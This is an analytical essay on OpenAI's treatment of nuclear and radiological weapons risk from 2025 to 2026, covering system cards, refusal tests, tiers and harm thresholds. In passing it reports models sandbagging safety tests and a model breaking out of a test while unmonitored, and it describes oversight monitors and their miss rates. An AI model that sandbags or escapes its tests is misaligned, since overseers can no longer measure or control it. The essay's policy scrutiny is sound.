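OpenAI has also complained that export rules hinder testing. In October 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House asking for general authorisations that would let vetted staff do CBRN safety work without a lengthy licensing process. The rules can treat sharing controlled technical information with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The request suggests that OpenAI still wanted to do such tests six months after the change, and that classification was not the only obstacle, since export controls can also cover unclassified information.

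In the same letter, Lehane proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and the government would build secure data centres for defence and intelligence work. Someone might worry about OpenAI's incentives here, because a company that hopes to run AI for the national security agencies has a reason to keep the nuclear laboratories happy, and perhaps to avoid a public finding that its models help people make weapons.

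No named critic in the coverage of the agreement raises the worry about a commercial conflict. Engadget comes nearest, calling the deal the latest move "apparently intended to curry favor with the Trump administration" and citing Sam Altman's $1 million donation to the inauguration. Its criticism does not extend to nuclear testing.

So far, OpenAI has disclosed giving Genesis researchers more than they pay it. Besides the Codex access and the research campaigns, it offered them up to $10 million of model usage for $2.5 million. The free or discounted use totals at most $14.5 million, a small part of the more than $800 million in partner commitments that the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced the same day. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that commitments of AI tools and computing credits had reached $2.4 billion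 by October, with OpenAI among the contributors. Companies often give away access to win customers later, so the small sums don't rule out a commercial motive. But that motive could also favour stricter testing, because a weapon built with OpenAI's help would probably end its standing with the laboratories.

Teun van der Weij had a different concern after reading the Vox article. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that at least some of the laboratory's staff do not seem worried about catastrophic risk from AI, and pointed to Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office, who told Vox that he and his colleagues don't discuss the probability of an AI catastrophe. This matters less for nuclear uplift, because a weapons scientist who doubts that AI will destroy humanity can still recognise when a chatbot has revealed a difficult step in building a bomb.

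The energy department's position is more awkward, because if its laboratories do test OpenAI's models for nuclear uplift, they will be judging products that the department is encouraging scientists to use. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said at the February 2025 event that AI development is a race the United States must win, and his department has since recruited OpenAI and its rivals into the Genesis Mission.

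## What has OpenAI done about nuclear and radiological risk since the change?

The first models OpenAI released under version 2 were o3, which it later took to Los Alamos, and the smaller o4-mini. It released both on 16 April 2025, the day after it published the policy. In their system card, OpenAI (2025) reported no test of how much either model could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

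### The first system card under version 2

None of the three nuclear tests in the o1 card remained. OpenAI had left the conversations with specialists out of the deep research card in February, and now it also left out both sets of multiple-choice questions. It reported results for the three Tracked Categories, and its Safety Advisory Group decided that neither model reached High in any of them.

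Cost is unlikely to explain the omission. OpenAI already had Hecla's questions, and a computer can mark multiple-choice answers. In the same card, OpenAI reported o3's score on a similar biological test, a set of unpublished multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge. It may have decided that the nuclear scores meant little, which would be reasonable, or it may have run the test and kept the results private. Either way, the public could no longer compare a new model with o1 or deep research on these questions.

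The timing was poor because OpenAI expected its models' capabilities to keep rising quickly, and wrote that they would probably cross the High threshold for biology "in the near future". Better reasoning in biology doesn't guarantee better answers on nuclear engineering, and o3-mini had done worse than o1 on the expert questions. This unevenness is a reason to run the nuclear test rather than guess from the biological one.

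The move to the Research Categories doesn't explain the silence on nuclear and radiological risk either, since OpenAI published findings on two other Research Categories, Long-range Autonomy and Sandbagging. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that o3 could complete, on its own and with 50% reliability, tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that both models sometimes sandbagged their tests.

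Government testers also had early access. The US AI Safety Institute looked at cyber and biological capabilities, and the UK AI Security Institute looked at cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous capabilities. OpenAI named no outside tester for nuclear or radiological risk.

In its April announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would continue to publish its preparedness findings with each frontier release. It cited six earlier releases as examples, at least three of which (o1, o3-mini and deep research) had included nuclear results. In Version 2 itself, OpenAI promised results only for the Tracked Categories, so it did not break that rule. The looser promise to share summaries of research "where feasible" is harder to reconcile with the card, because OpenAI had published such summaries three times in the previous five months.

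### What the refusal tests cover

OpenAI did report refusal tests, which version 2 had also promised, but none specifically on nuclear or radiological weapons. The nearest category is "illicit/violent", one of about a dozen types of harmful request. An automated grader checked whether each answer broke OpenAI's rules. Both models scored 100% on the standard set of illicit/violent requests and 96% on a harder set, the same as o1.

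These scores are good, but they don't show how the models handle questions about radioactive sources, because OpenAI did not break the category down by weapon. If such questions made up 4% of the harder set, a model could answer every one of them and still score 96%. The results for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, have the same limitation. Both models resisted at least 96% of those attempts, but that figure combines all subjects.

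Of the other safeguards, one clearly covers nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI filtered its training data to remove sensitive content that could help CBRN weapons spread. The newer protections were for biology and chemistry. OpenAI had built a monitor that could block answers on those subjects, and it checked the monitor against 309 unsafe conversations that testers had flagged during about a thousand hours of testing. The monitor would have missed four. OpenAI reported no similar test for nuclear or radiological requests.

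One card from April 2025 can't show whether OpenAI resumed nuclear tests for later models such as Astra. The next policy document gives a better idea of how far the promised research had progressed.

### CBRN returns in a legal document

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act. The document serves as the "Frontier AI Framework" that California requires and, for the EU, as the public summary of a longer safety and security framework.

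CBRN is one of four risk categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, along with cyber offense, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI defined the CBRN category as the risk of enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making them much easier to attempt or much more damaging. The definition covers weapons or materials from their design and acquisition to their use, which is broader than the 2025 description of the Research Category, which concerned creating a threat. A model that helped a thief find and move a hospital's radioactive source could fall under the new wording even if it gave no help with building a device.

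The law is the most likely reason for the return of nuclear and radiological risk to OpenAI's commitments. OpenAI did not announce that it had reconsidered nuclear risk. It wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and that its practices sometimes go further than the law requires. Both policies were in force, but the legal document made the broader commitment on nuclear and radiological weapons. It listed them among the risks OpenAI must assess and reduce, while the framework listed them as a subject for research.

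The second policy restores some of what version 2 removed. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model until it has reduced any unacceptable risk that remains after safeguards. For models it deploys, it will record why it considers the risks acceptable and what might change that judgement. It also promises to document its assessments in a report on each covered model and to publish details in system cards or elsewhere. Read literally, these commitments all apply to nuclear and radiological risk.

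OpenAI also set deadlines, which it had not done for the nuclear research in version 2, so an outsider could at least notice if it missed one. It will decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will assess the framework itself at least once every 12 months, and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days.

The document is narrower than the Preparedness Framework in that it applies only to models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on how much computing power went into training. A smaller model trained specially on nuclear engineering might fall outside it.

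### The tiers leave nuclear weapons out

To judge how serious a CBRN capability is, OpenAI uses three tiers.

| Tier | What the model can do | Weapons named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add little to public information or a search engine, give minor uplift, or lower barriers for experts | None |
| 2 | Give novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | Biological and chemical |
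| 3 | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention | Biological for the automated cycle; none for the novel threat, though the example is a biological agent |

The 2023 framework would have rated a model High if it could guide a student with one physics course through building a working dirty bomb. The 2026 document has no tier for that capability. The help is too great for Tier 1. Tier 2 covers people with the student's level of training, but only for biological and chemical threats, and Tier 3 requires either a novel threat or an automated biological one.

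A model that gave a state's engineers the missing steps for a standard fission bomb might count as Tier 1, because that tier includes lowering barriers for experts. That would put it in the same tier as a model that finds relevant papers. Only a new kind of nuclear or radiological threat could reach Tier 3, and only if "novel threat vector" is read broadly.

The lack of nuclear and radiological tiers matters because OpenAI uses its tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Before deployment, it runs tests with preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a new tier. It also allows a margin for error, and has sometimes treated a model as having reached a tier because it could not rule that out. The same precaution would be sensible for nuclear risk, where classified information limits testing, but OpenAI has no nuclear or radiological tier to apply it to.

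OpenAI can still take nuclear and radiological weapons into account. It wrote that it makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence and consults outside experts, so a worrying nuclear finding could stop a release even without a tier. It also wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of CBRN harms, which should include both kinds. The document contains no such estimate for either, and outsiders would have no stated limit to check a decision against.

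OpenAI wrote three tiers for loss of control, even though that risk is also hard to measure, and warned that most of their content was exploratory and might change substantially. It set no tiers for harmful manipulation, but said that it was still at an early stage and that monitoring after release would probably work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI could have drafted provisional tiers for nuclear and radiological risk, as it did for loss of control.

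### The 2025 argument, repeated

OpenAI explained its treatment of nuclear and radiological threats in almost the same words about secrecy and physical barriers that it had used in version 2. The new paragraph is shorter, and most of what OpenAI cut applied to radiological weapons. OpenAI introduced the paragraph as covering both kinds of threat but gave facts only about nuclear weapons. It also dropped the statement that it tests how well its models refuse high-risk questions about weapons, though it may still run those tests. It wrote that it builds safeguards "principally" against biological and chemical threats.

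By May 2026, OpenAI's circumstances had changed more than its argument, because o3 had been running on Los Alamos's classified network for about nine months. This weakened the excuse that testing for uplift requires a classified setting. OpenAI could have explained whether the arrangement made such tests possible, but the paragraph does not mention it.

The document also presents the promised research as unfinished. OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to research and develop threat models" for nuclear and radiological risks and talk to national security officials about how to assess them. "Continue" implies that some work had taken place, but after thirteen months the document included no threat model, finding or date. Even a one-page description of the most plausible ways a model could help, without the sensitive steps, would have been a start.

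### What counts as a catastrophe

In the 2026 document, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. In version 2, the threshold was thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. The new threshold is at least 20 times lower for deaths and at least 100 times lower for money.

This makes the biggest difference for radiological weapons. Suppose a dirty bomb in a business district kills eight people and contaminates 12 office buildings, each worth $100 million, leaving them unusable. The $1.2 billion property loss is enough to meet the 2026 definition, despite the small number of deaths. Under version 2, the same attack is far too small on both measures.

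The model must also have materially contributed to the attack. The incident would not count if the model only repeated a few facts from an encyclopedia, however much damage the bomb did. The case would be much clearer if the model had helped the attacker obtain the material, shield it and build the device.

By OpenAI's own definition, a model that makes a radiological attack possible can create a systemic risk, the kind of risk the document is meant to manage. So the best argument for leaving radiological weapons out of the Tracked Categories, that an attack would probably not be severe enough, does not work here. OpenAI nevertheless set no tier for this risk.

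Nuclear weapons are severe under either definition. For them, the lower figures change little, and the missing tier is the whole problem.

### The rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin, the company said most of the document dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building. However, OpenAI had already replaced the nuclear part in April 2025.

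OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, was mainly about controlling models that act on their own. The company's new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to computing costs, and OpenAI made it mandatory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its most capable models.

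Such monitoring might also catch a user seeking help with a weapon, if OpenAI trained it to look for that. But OpenAI built it after a model broke out of a test, which is a different problem from a person asking a chatbot about cobalt sources.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the company had not been monitoring the model that broke out because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI made that mistake in cybersecurity, a category it tracks and tests. Its judgement of nuclear and radiological capability deserves less confidence because it is supported by less published testing.

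OpenAI kept using the existing framework that autumn. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and linked the rating to the April 2025 announcement of version 2 of the framework. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported the same rating for GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. The second rating is weaker evidence that version 2 was still in force, because a new version could also call its top level Critical.

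OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposes that developers write structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify this, but did not identify it as the rewritten Preparedness Framework. The proposed guidelines concern training and misbehaviour by the model itself, so they would not necessarily require an argument about nuclear misuse.

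On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how the company now controls models during research, use by its own staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access. The account is organised by stage of development, not by type of weapon.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by then. If it hasn't, version 2 still applies, and nuclear and radiological capability is still a Research Category with no threshold.
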